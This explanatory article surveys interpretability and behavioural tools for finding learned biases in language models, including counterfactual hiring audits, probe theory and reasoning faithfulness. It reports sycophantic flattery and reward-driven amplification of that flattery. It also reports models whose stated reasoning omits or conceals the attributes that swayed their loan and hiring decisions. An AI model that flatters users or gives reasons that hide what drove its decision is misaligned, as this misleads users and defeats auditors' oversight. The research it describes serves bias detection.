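# Interpretability tools for detecting and steering learned biases in neural networks

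## Learned biases and what can be seen inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, changing them a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples score better. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring method, but not what the network learns from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point at the start of its survey of interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Networks learn some systematic preferences that no engineer intended. Interpretability researchers have built tools that look for these preferences in a network's internal numbers, and others that try to change them.

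### What counts as a bias

Here, a bias is a systematic shift in a model's output caused by an attribute of the input. Whether the shift is wrong is a separate question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It reports that a language model invited about 4 percentage points more applicants to interview when the résumé mentioned Spanish. An employer might want this for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but for a job where Spanish is irrelevant, the same shift could amount to a preference by ethnicity.

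Hiring gives the cleanest examples, because an experimenter can change the name on an application and leave the rest alone. Two inputs that differ in only one attribute are called a counterfactual pair. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 such pairs, with a distinctively White name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other, and asked whether to offer each candidate a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The name made no difference in the other 94% of pairs, so a person reading decisions one by one would probably never notice the gap. Every later model in the study showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names,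 of up to 3.01 percentage points. A gap in either direction is a bias by the definition above.

Comparing paired résumés isolates the effect of gender only if the two versions match in everything else. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and the estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. But the versions also differed in descriptive wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). When the researchers varied the wording separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where their effect was detectable, and the wording accounted for the rest. In Gao and colleagues' study, by contrast, most of the newer models favoured women for the phone screen. The two sets of models overlap only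 in part, but the contrast suggests that the direction of a bias can depend on which decision the model is asked to make.

In an older example from image classification, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial system labelled a cow correctly in an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach. They then trained their own classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19% of animals wrong at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% wrong at new sites, although the species were the same. In both cases, the scene behind the animal affected the output.

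In chat models the attribute can be the user's own opinion. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of an online forum had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The flattery can be hard to spot, and participants in the study rated flattering and unflattering models as equally objective. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the reply said his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

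Because agreement is often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word sycophancy only for agreement where the situation calls for correction. Someone therefore has to judge the user's claim before judging the model.

### How training produces biases

Some biases come directly from patterns in the training data. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. If that text associates certain names with certain jobs, a model that reproduces the association will predict better. Gao and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, and that later rounds of training pushed newer models the other way and then towards neutrality. Their explanation is plausible given the release dates, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not examine any training data.

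Shortcuts are patterns that are easier to learn than the rule the engineers intended. Waterbirds, a standard test for them, asks a classifier to tell land birds from water birds in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. According to Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, the training set contains 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training tends to stop at this shortcut. Once the background gives confident correct answers on most images, the error on those images is close to zero. Training works by reducing error, so it then does little to make the network learn the shape of a bird.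 The network may memorise the exceptions instead. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) adds that networks also adopt colour and texture as shortcuts.

This result is easy to miss when looking only at average accuracy. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, an ordinary classifier scored 93.6% overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four groups. When they removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, accuracy on the worst group fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

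The third route runs through rewards. Developers usually finish a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that score well. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and any tilt in it grows under training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. In the idealised case, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

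$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time and corrects it half the time, and that every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting one. At $\beta = 1$ the agreeing answers gain a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, and the model now agrees 73% of the time. At $\beta = 3$ it agrees 95% of the time. The preference in the reward has not changed at all between the two cases.

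Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

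Human preference for flattery is too simple an explanation for why models flatter. In three collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and that the margin was often largest where the user was right. For false claims on moral and personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in one collection and trailed by 2.3 points in another. They raise the possibility that a model learns to agree from examples where agreement was deserved, and then also agrees where it is not.

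A failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Results from the standard tests before release looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

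### Inside a transformer

Modern chat models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, so the list at one position can reflect words that appeared earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head that brings "Golden Gate" to the position of the word "Bridge", where an MLP can combine the two into a representation of the landmark.

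Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream. For one token, after $L$ layers,

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the list the token started with, $a_l$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

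An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, often the residual stream at a chosen token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because each layer adds to the stream, information about an applicant's name that an early layer adds can affect the decision many layers later. This additive structure also lets researchers separate the computation into parts and look for a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse set of components and connections responsible for a given behaviour.

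### Concepts as directions

An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that a point lies further along a direction when the concept is more strongly present. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of this idea, in which some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all of them do. A good deal of experimental evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form is false for at least some models, so a method that looks only for directions could miss a bias that is represented differently.

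The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average activation from another's. Take four invented résumés, with activations of two numbers each:

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Junior applicant | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Senior applicant | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |

The men's average is (4, 2) and the women's is (2, 4), so the difference of means is $d$ = (2, −2). We find where a résumé falls along $d$ by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For (3, 1), this gives 3×2 + 1×(−2) = 4. Both men's résumés score 4 and both women's score −4, so $d$ separates the two groups perfectly. Neither entry alone does this, because the value 3 occurs for both sexes in both positions.

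The method requires the groups to be alike in everything else, which counterfactual pairs help ensure. If the only résumés available were a senior man's and a junior woman's, the difference would be (5, 3) − (1, 3) = (4, 0), which mixes gender with seniority.

### Present or used

A direction that separates the groups shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the rest of the network scores applicants by adding the two entries. Both junior applicants get 4, both senior applicants get 8, and the names make no difference, although anyone with access to the activations could still tell the men from the women. Now suppose the network gives the second entry only half weight. The junior man gets 3.5 and the junior woman 2.5, the senior man gets 6.5 and the senior woman 5.5, so the model has a bias of one point. The activations are identical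 in the two cases, but the later computation applies a different weighting $w$. The size of the bias is $w \cdot d$, which in the second case is 1×2 + 0.5×(−2) = 1.

In a real network, the later computation is rarely a weighted sum that researchers can write down, so they have to intervene on the activations and observe the output. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers in the late 2010s catalogued a wide range of information present in networks, and they caution that the field still needs to think carefully about what conclusions such findings support.

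A bias can be hard to find even with access to a network's internals. It may appear only in some contexts. Keita and colleagues cite hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which instructions against bias failed once the prompt included realistic detail, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 points. A bias may also be spread across components that have other functions. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of thing, and that some representations seem to span more than one layer. Finally, the model's written reasoning may omit the bias. In a loan application from Arcuschin and colleagues' study, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision, but the reasoning mentioned only the finances. They call this an unverbalized bias.

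Probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, can show that information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers remove or replace an internal value and measure how the output changes. Changing a bias requires an edit and a check on what else the edit affects, because real edits seldom remove all of a bias and nothing else. In the invented example, though, deleting the part of each activation that lies along $d$ moves both junior résumés to (2, 2) and both senior ones to (4, 4), which closes the gap between the sexes and keeps the difference in seniority.

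The hardest question is whether a tool would find a bias that nobody had suspected. A difference of means cannot, because someone must first suspect that names matter and sort the résumés accordingly. Methods that need no such labels might do better. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of candidate features. One way to test this is to deliberately train a bias into a model and give the model to investigators who do not know what the bias is.

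## Behavioural experiments: biases that answers and stated reasons do not reveal

Many developers sell access to a model without releasing its weights, so outside researchers often have only the inputs they send and the text they get back. Tools that work under this restriction are called black-box tools. They can still reveal a lot, because an experimenter can run counterfactual pairs and compare any change in the model's decision with its stated reasons.

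### Explicit and implicit tests

The simplest way to test for bias is to ask about it openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by giving GPT-4 several standard tests of this kind. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions that ask which of two people did something but don't give enough information to tell. A model that relies on stereotypes will pick one. GPT-4 answered 98% of these questions correctly by saying that it lacked the information. It also treated social groups almost alike on 70 yes-or-no decisions.

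The researchers then adapted an indirect test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key. The version for language models replaces reaction times with choices: the model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names or labels beside each. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the score as

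$$s = p_A + p_B - 1,$$

where $p_A$ is the share of words in one category that the model pairs with the group the stereotype links to it, and $p_B$ is the same share for the opposite category and group. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. In another it gave five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities to girls, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

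Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. But the task forced the models to pair words, and associating words is different from making a decision, so they added decision tasks. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. The decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 topics, but less strongly than the word pairings.

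These decision tasks make candidates compete for roles because psychologists have found that comparing two people brings out implicit bias better than rating each one separately. This design makes the results less applicable to ordinary screening, where an employer can interview both candidates. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive post and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Gao and colleagues had models judge candidates separately and found no preference for white names in newer models. Both results can be right, since the models and the tasks differ.

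Larger models tend to score higher on the word test. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found the same pattern in medical settings, where ChatGPT-4o averaged 0.45 and the very small Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.22. The paper suggests that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes. Alternatively, a model too weak to follow the task may pair words more or less at random, which would give an average score of 0.

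Scores on the word test also depend on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Apsel and Jones ran it on fifteen stereotypes with and without such reasoning:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models (GPT-4.1 and o3), so differences in training may explain part of the drop. The Claude row avoids this problem because it compares one model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation that "cause" gets from appearing near words like "damage", so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. The largest drops were on well-known stereotypes, such as race and guilt or gender and career. Some models may recognise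 a stereotype when they reason about the task, and then avoid it. If so, a low score would be a poor guide to decisions in which the stereotype is harder to recognise.

### An automated search for unverbalized biases

All of these tests start with a stereotype someone already had in mind. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted a method that would propose candidate biases itself, and they looked specifically for unverbalized biases, which do not appear in a model's written reasoning.

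The pipeline starts with a set of inputs for one task, such as loan applications, sorts them into ten clusters of similar inputs, and takes three from each. A language model receives these thirty examples, but none of the tested model's decisions, and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. For each attribute, it also writes one instruction for adding the attribute to an input and one for removing it.

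A second language model follows the instructions and writes two versions of each input. The versions should differ only in the attribute being tested, but they often differ in other ways. When asked to lengthen a résumé, the model added new achievements, and when asked to swap a prestigious university for a community college, it also changed the bachelor's degree to a two-year degree. A third model therefore grades up to 100 pairs per attribute, and the pipeline drops the attribute if fewer than three quarters of the pairs isolate it well. This check removed 235 of 556 attributes (42%). A human grader scored a sample of 75 pairs on a five-point scale and came within one point of the model's grade 80% of the time.

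Next, the model under test makes its decisions on the original inputs and writes out its reasoning. If more than 30% of the responses cite an attribute as a factor in their reasoning, the pipeline drops that attribute, since its role is already disclosed. The remaining attributes go on to the paired test. The model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs at first, then on more at each later stage. Testing of an attribute stops early once the evidence is strong enough or has almost no chance of becoming so.

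When the two versions of an input lead to different decisions, another language model reads the reasoning for both and judges whether either cites the attribute as a factor. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count. The pipeline drops any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of these flipped cases. Moving the threshold anywhere between 20% and 40% would affect few attributes, because only about 8% had a rate in that range.

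### Testing the decisions that flip

To decide whether an attribute has an effect, the pipeline uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision flipped. Suppose a model decides on 100 pairs of loan applications, identical except that one version mentions a minority religion and the other a majority religion. In 82 pairs it makes the same decision twice. In 14 it approves only the minority version, and in 4 only the majority version. With $b$ and $c$ for these last two counts, the test statistic is

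$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(14-4)^2}{14+4} \approx 5.6.$$

If religion made no difference, flips would be equally likely in either direction, and a value at least this high would come up about 2% of the time. A split of 10 to 8 would give only 0.2, a value that chance alone would reach more than half the time. The size of the effect is measured separately, by the difference in approval rates, which here is 14 − 4 = 10 flips in 100 pairs, or 10 percentage points.

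A 2% chance of a false alarm is low for one test but not for many. If 100 attributes had no effect at all, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about five. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the 14 to 4 split no longer passes. The same proportions in 1,000 pairs (140 to 40) would pass easily, with a statistic of 55.6, which is why the pipeline needs so many inputs. The researchers estimate that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them flipping, and a corrected level of 0.001, the test would detect an effect of about 4.6 percentage points four times out of five, so it will miss many smaller effects.

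The test also protects against noise in the model's answers. The researchers ran the models with some randomness switched on and took one response per version, so the same application could get a different decision on a second try. A single flipped pair therefore proves little, and the evidence for bias is the imbalance between the number of flips in each direction. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about free text. Any one output is just one of many the model could have produced, and a bias may appear in the less likely ones. The paper's tool therefore combines hundreds of generated continuations before comparing groups.

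### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The tasks were hiring (1,336 résumés), loans (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications). They found 52 unverbalized biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points, with a maximum of 6.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared in its stated reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. This percentage may understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence, because some flips may have been noise. The published effect size and significance level imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130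 were noise, then about as many of the 220 were too, and religion caused only the remaining 90 or so. The reasoning mentioned religion in about 43 flipped cases. Even if all 43 were among those 90, the model still failed to mention religion in about half of the decisions that religion changed.

The same model approved applicants 6 points more often when the application described them as belonging to an ethnic minority, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of flipped cases. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, the model described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised possible fraud and rejected the loan. When it called him African American, the model described a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The pair might be a chance flip, for the reason above, but it shows how the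 model can use the same fact to justify opposite decisions without mentioning ethnicity.

All the gender biases favoured women, and all the biases by race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence of this. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so it cannot show whether the preference for women would hold when hiring nurses, for example.

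The pipeline also found attributes that earlier audits of these tasks had not covered. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and both Gemma models and Gemini approved more when the English was free of errors. QwQ-32B preferred résumés that mentioned Spanish. To test whether this preference extended to other languages, the researchers tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German were between −2.5 and 2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This pattern fits a response to perceived ethnicity better than a preference for language skills, but none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

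Excluding Grok, the pipeline ran 1,926 tests (321 attributes on each of six models). It dropped 1,554 of them, or 81%, because the reasoning cited the attribute too often. For instance, living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location in every case where the decision flipped. Another 323 tests showed no significant effect, which left 49 unverbalized biases. More than half of the 1,554 were dropped at the first filter, before anyone had tested whether the attribute affected decisions, so they cannot all be counted as biases the models disclosed. Written reasoning still discloses a good deal, but its omissions are not random, since 43 of the 49 unverbalized biases concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion.

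Whether a model cites an attribute can also depend on the task. Good English went unmentioned in the loan decisions. In hiring it raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time, so the pipeline did not count it as an unverbalized bias there. An audit that looks only for unverbalized biases would miss the much larger effect in hiring. Grok had just three unverbalized biases, partly because it comments on demographics so freely. It mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so its low count is not evidence that it is less biased.

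To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a given bias, secretly in 40 test cases and openly in another 40. The pipeline detected 34 of the secret biases and excluded all of the open ones. In the six misses, it wrongly classified the attribute as cited in the reasoning. Such errors cause it to miss real biases, which is better than reporting false ones. A model instructed to be biased may behave differently from one that learned its bias in training, so the 85% detection rate may not hold for learned biases.

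### Which influences the reasoning mentions

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied the same problem in models that take both images and text. They asked the models which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added a cue that pointed to either the correct or the wrong answer. Some cues were blatant, such as a written hint, and others were subtle, such as a thicker box around one object or which object was on the left. The gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading cues measures how much a model relies on them. When a cue changed the answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or left it out.

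Explanations from models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often cited the use of a written hint. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box or the position of the objects, although both changed the models' answers. Explanations from the other models mentioned almost none of the cues, however large the effect.

A similar split appeared on two standard image collections. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, every model acknowledged at a significant rate that it had used the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where most blond people are women, no model admitted using gender to judge hair colour, though many mentioned the person's gender. (These comparisons use different photographs rather than matched pairs, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from harder pictures.)

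Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention an influence when it sounds reasonable to rely on, such as a hint or a lake behind a bird, but not when it is something like gender or the thickness of a line. They present this as a guess, without a theory behind it, but it fits the loan and hiring results, where models openly cited location but seldom race. If the guess is right, written reasoning is least reliable for the biases that an auditor most wants to find.

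They also noticed that models sometimes reasoned toward the correct answer and then switched to the one the cue suggested. These reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, and they could serve as a warning sign even when the reasoning never mentions the cue. The reversals were rarer with visual cues, which are also the cues models mention least.

It is less clear whether training a model to reason makes its reasoning mention more of what influences its answers. The image experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps, but Arcuschin and colleagues found no difference on a loan task between QwQ-32B and a conventionally trained model built on the same base. The reasoning cited the attribute for 96 of 99 significant effects in QwQ-32B and for 104 of 107 in the other model. The training may make models more likely to mention cues inserted into a question while having little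 effect on whether they mention preferences learned from data, but the loan comparison covers only one pair of models on one task.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, took a more statistical approach. They gave BBQ questions to five small open models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, and had a larger model label each piece of reasoning as biased or not. They counted an answer as biased if it was wrong. The two labels did go together, but only moderately: the correlation stayed below 0.6 for every model and all eleven types of bias, and for age, nationality and economic status it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

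These correlations are probably too low, because the labels are rough. A wrong answer to a BBQ question can be an ordinary mistake rather than a sign of bias, and the larger model will have mislabelled some of the reasoning. Both kinds of error would lower the measured correlation even if biased reasoning and biased answers always occurred together. Still, the result is a reason to test the answers directly rather than judge them by the tone of the reasoning.

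Rajwal and colleagues also put a model's own earlier reasoning back into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning generally made the answers fairer, and biased reasoning made them less fair. The written reasoning can therefore influence the answer, even though it is an incomplete record of what produced it.

### What testing from outside cannot settle

Ethnicity could have biased the decision on the janitor's loan in at least two ways. It may have changed how the model weighed the income as it wrote, with the decision following from what it had written. Or the model may have settled on a decision early and then produced reasons to fit. Both would produce the same text. Flipped decisions show that an attribute matters, but not which parts of the network respond to it or where to intervene. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to the interpretability work of Karvonen and Marks,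 who studied models' internals using the same hiring data.

A search can also find only the biases it tests for. The pipeline's candidates come from a language model that reads thirty inputs, so the pipeline never tests an attribute that this model does not propose or that has no short name. Repeating the search helps a little. Five runs on the same model and task found a preference for women every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice, so failing to find a bias in one run is weak evidence that the model being tested does not have it.

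It is also hard to tell why a model omits an influence from its stated reasons. By the time it writes them, the network may have no usable information about what tipped the decision, or it may have the information but have learned in training to leave such things out. Models can conceal an influence when instructed to. When Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Republican, it mentioned this identity in 18% of cases. When they also told it to hide the identity, the mentions fell to zero, while its answers shifted at least as much as before. But Claude Sonnet 4 had no such instruction when it did not mention religion in its reasons for loan decisions. To distinguish concealment from lack of access, researchers would need the network's activations, so that they could check whether it still represents the applicant's religion while it writes its reasons.

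## Theory: when a linear probe can detect a bias at all

Researchers can train a linear probe to check whether a model still represents an applicant's religion while it writes its reasons. The probe scores each activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Researchers then measure the AUC, which is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

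A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information. An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the information is missing or that the test is too weak to find it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how strong a test has to be before a result near 0.5 counts as evidence that the information is missing.

### What a probe's score depends on

The separation, $s$, is the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. At $s = 1$ the groups overlap heavily, and at $s = 8$ they hardly overlap. The formula is $s^2 = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a group.

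The purity, $\alpha$, is the share of texts that carry any cue to the group, such as "she" or "Muslim". An application from a woman that never hints at her gender still belongs to the women's group, but it contains no signal of gender that the probe can detect. The sample size, $n$, is the number of texts in the test. The basic formula omits a fourth quantity, curvature, which matters only if the activations lie on a curved surface.

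Hai and Li assume that each group's activations form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster, that both clusters have the same spread, and that texts without a cue lie exactly midway between them. The best AUC any linear probe can then reach is

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

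Each term covers one kind of pair. With probability $\alpha^2$, both texts carry a cue. Their average scores differ by $s$, and the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the probe orders them correctly with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, only one text carries a cue. The other text's average score lies at the midpoint, so the averages differ by only $s/2$. With probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, neither text carries a cue, and the probe orders them correctly half the time by chance.

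### Why counterfactual pairs flatter a probe

Suppose $s = 8$ and 30% of the texts carry a cue. The three terms are 0.09 × 1.000, 0.42 × 0.998 and 0.49 × 0.5, which add up to 0.754. Nearly all of the probe's errors come from the 49% of pairs with no cue in either text. If every text carries a cue, the same probe on the same model scores above 0.9999.

The second case is counterfactual pairs, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Both sentences state the gender, so $\alpha = 1$, and the AUC already exceeds 0.997 at $s = 4$. A perfect score on such pairs therefore can't show which of two models separates the groups more widely. It is also weak evidence of how well the probe will work on ordinary text, where most sentences mention no demographic attribute.

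### How many texts an audit needs

Even if the scores are unrelated to the groups, the AUC on a finite sample will rarely be exactly 0.5. With $n$ texts split equally between two groups, it varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. For 100 texts that is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 would be unremarkable.

A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Auditors often aim for 80% power while allowing false alarms 5% of the time. The best AUC must then exceed 0.5 by at least $(z_{\text{alarm}} + z_{\text{power}})/\sqrt{3n}$, where the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and equal 1.64 and 0.84 for these targets. When $s$ and $\alpha$ are both small, the excess over 0.5 is roughly $\alpha s/(2\sqrt\pi)$. Setting the two equal gives the smallest purity at which the test has the desired power:

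$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{\text{alarm}} + z_{\text{power}})}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

For $s = 1$ and 2,500 texts, this is 2.05 × 2.49 / 50, or about 0.10, so at least a tenth of the texts must carry a cue. If only 5% do, the audit needs about 10,400 texts, because halving the purity quadruples the required sample.

The approximation breaks down when the groups are far apart. Solving the full formula for 2,500 texts gives these thresholds:

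| Separation $s$ | Approximate threshold | Threshold from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 2.9% |

At $s = 8$ the shortcut is too optimistic by more than a factor of two. Once the probe correctly orders nearly every pair that contains a cue, moving the groups further apart doesn't help. Hai and Li note that above a separation of about 6, the threshold becomes $(z_{\text{alarm}} + z_{\text{power}})/\sqrt{3n}$, which doesn't depend on $s$. All the separations they measured on their main test sentences were in this range, so the shortcut doesn't apply to them.

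Even the full formula is a best case, since it assumes the auditor already has the best possible probe. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the true separation, probes trained on data needed a purity about 2 to 2.5 times higher than the formula predicted. When cues are weak, this would mean needing roughly four to six times as many texts.

Cross-validation reuses the same texts for training and testing. The auditor splits the data into parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the others. In runs on pure noise, this made chance results vary 17% to 31% more than expected from $1/\sqrt{3n}$. An earlier version of the researchers' test also counted five reshuffles of one dataset as five independent results, and it raised false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. The researchers now multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which brought false alarms below 5% but nearly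 doubles the sample an audit needs.

### Curved representations

A linear probe measures only straight-line distance. If activations lie on a curved surface, two groups can be far apart along the surface but fairly close in a straight line. In the same way, a trip from pole to pole covers about 20,000 km of the Earth's surface, but a straight tunnel would be less than 13,000 km long.

On a sphere of curvature $\kappa$, the radius is $1/\sqrt\kappa$, so no two points are more than $2/\sqrt\kappa$ apart in a straight line. If the within-group spread along that line is $\sigma$, a linear probe's AUC can't exceed about $\Phi(\sqrt2/(\sigma\sqrt\kappa))$. For $\kappa = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is 0.92, however far apart the groups are along the surface.

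A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, could in principle follow the surface and exceed the ceiling, but purity would still limit it because no probe can distinguish two texts that both lack cues. Under the assumptions above, it also can't rank texts better than the best linear score does.

The evidence that nonlinear probes can exceed the ceiling is weaker than Hai and Li suggest. They write in their abstract that an experiment confirms the ceiling applies only to linear probes, but the nonlinear probes in that experiment recovered none of the lost accuracy. In one setting the linear probe scored 0.933, and an ideal classifier that knew the exact sphere scored 0.934. The simulated noise moved points in every direction, so it blurred their positions along the surface as well as pushing them off it. Exceeding the ceiling would require noise that stays within the surface.

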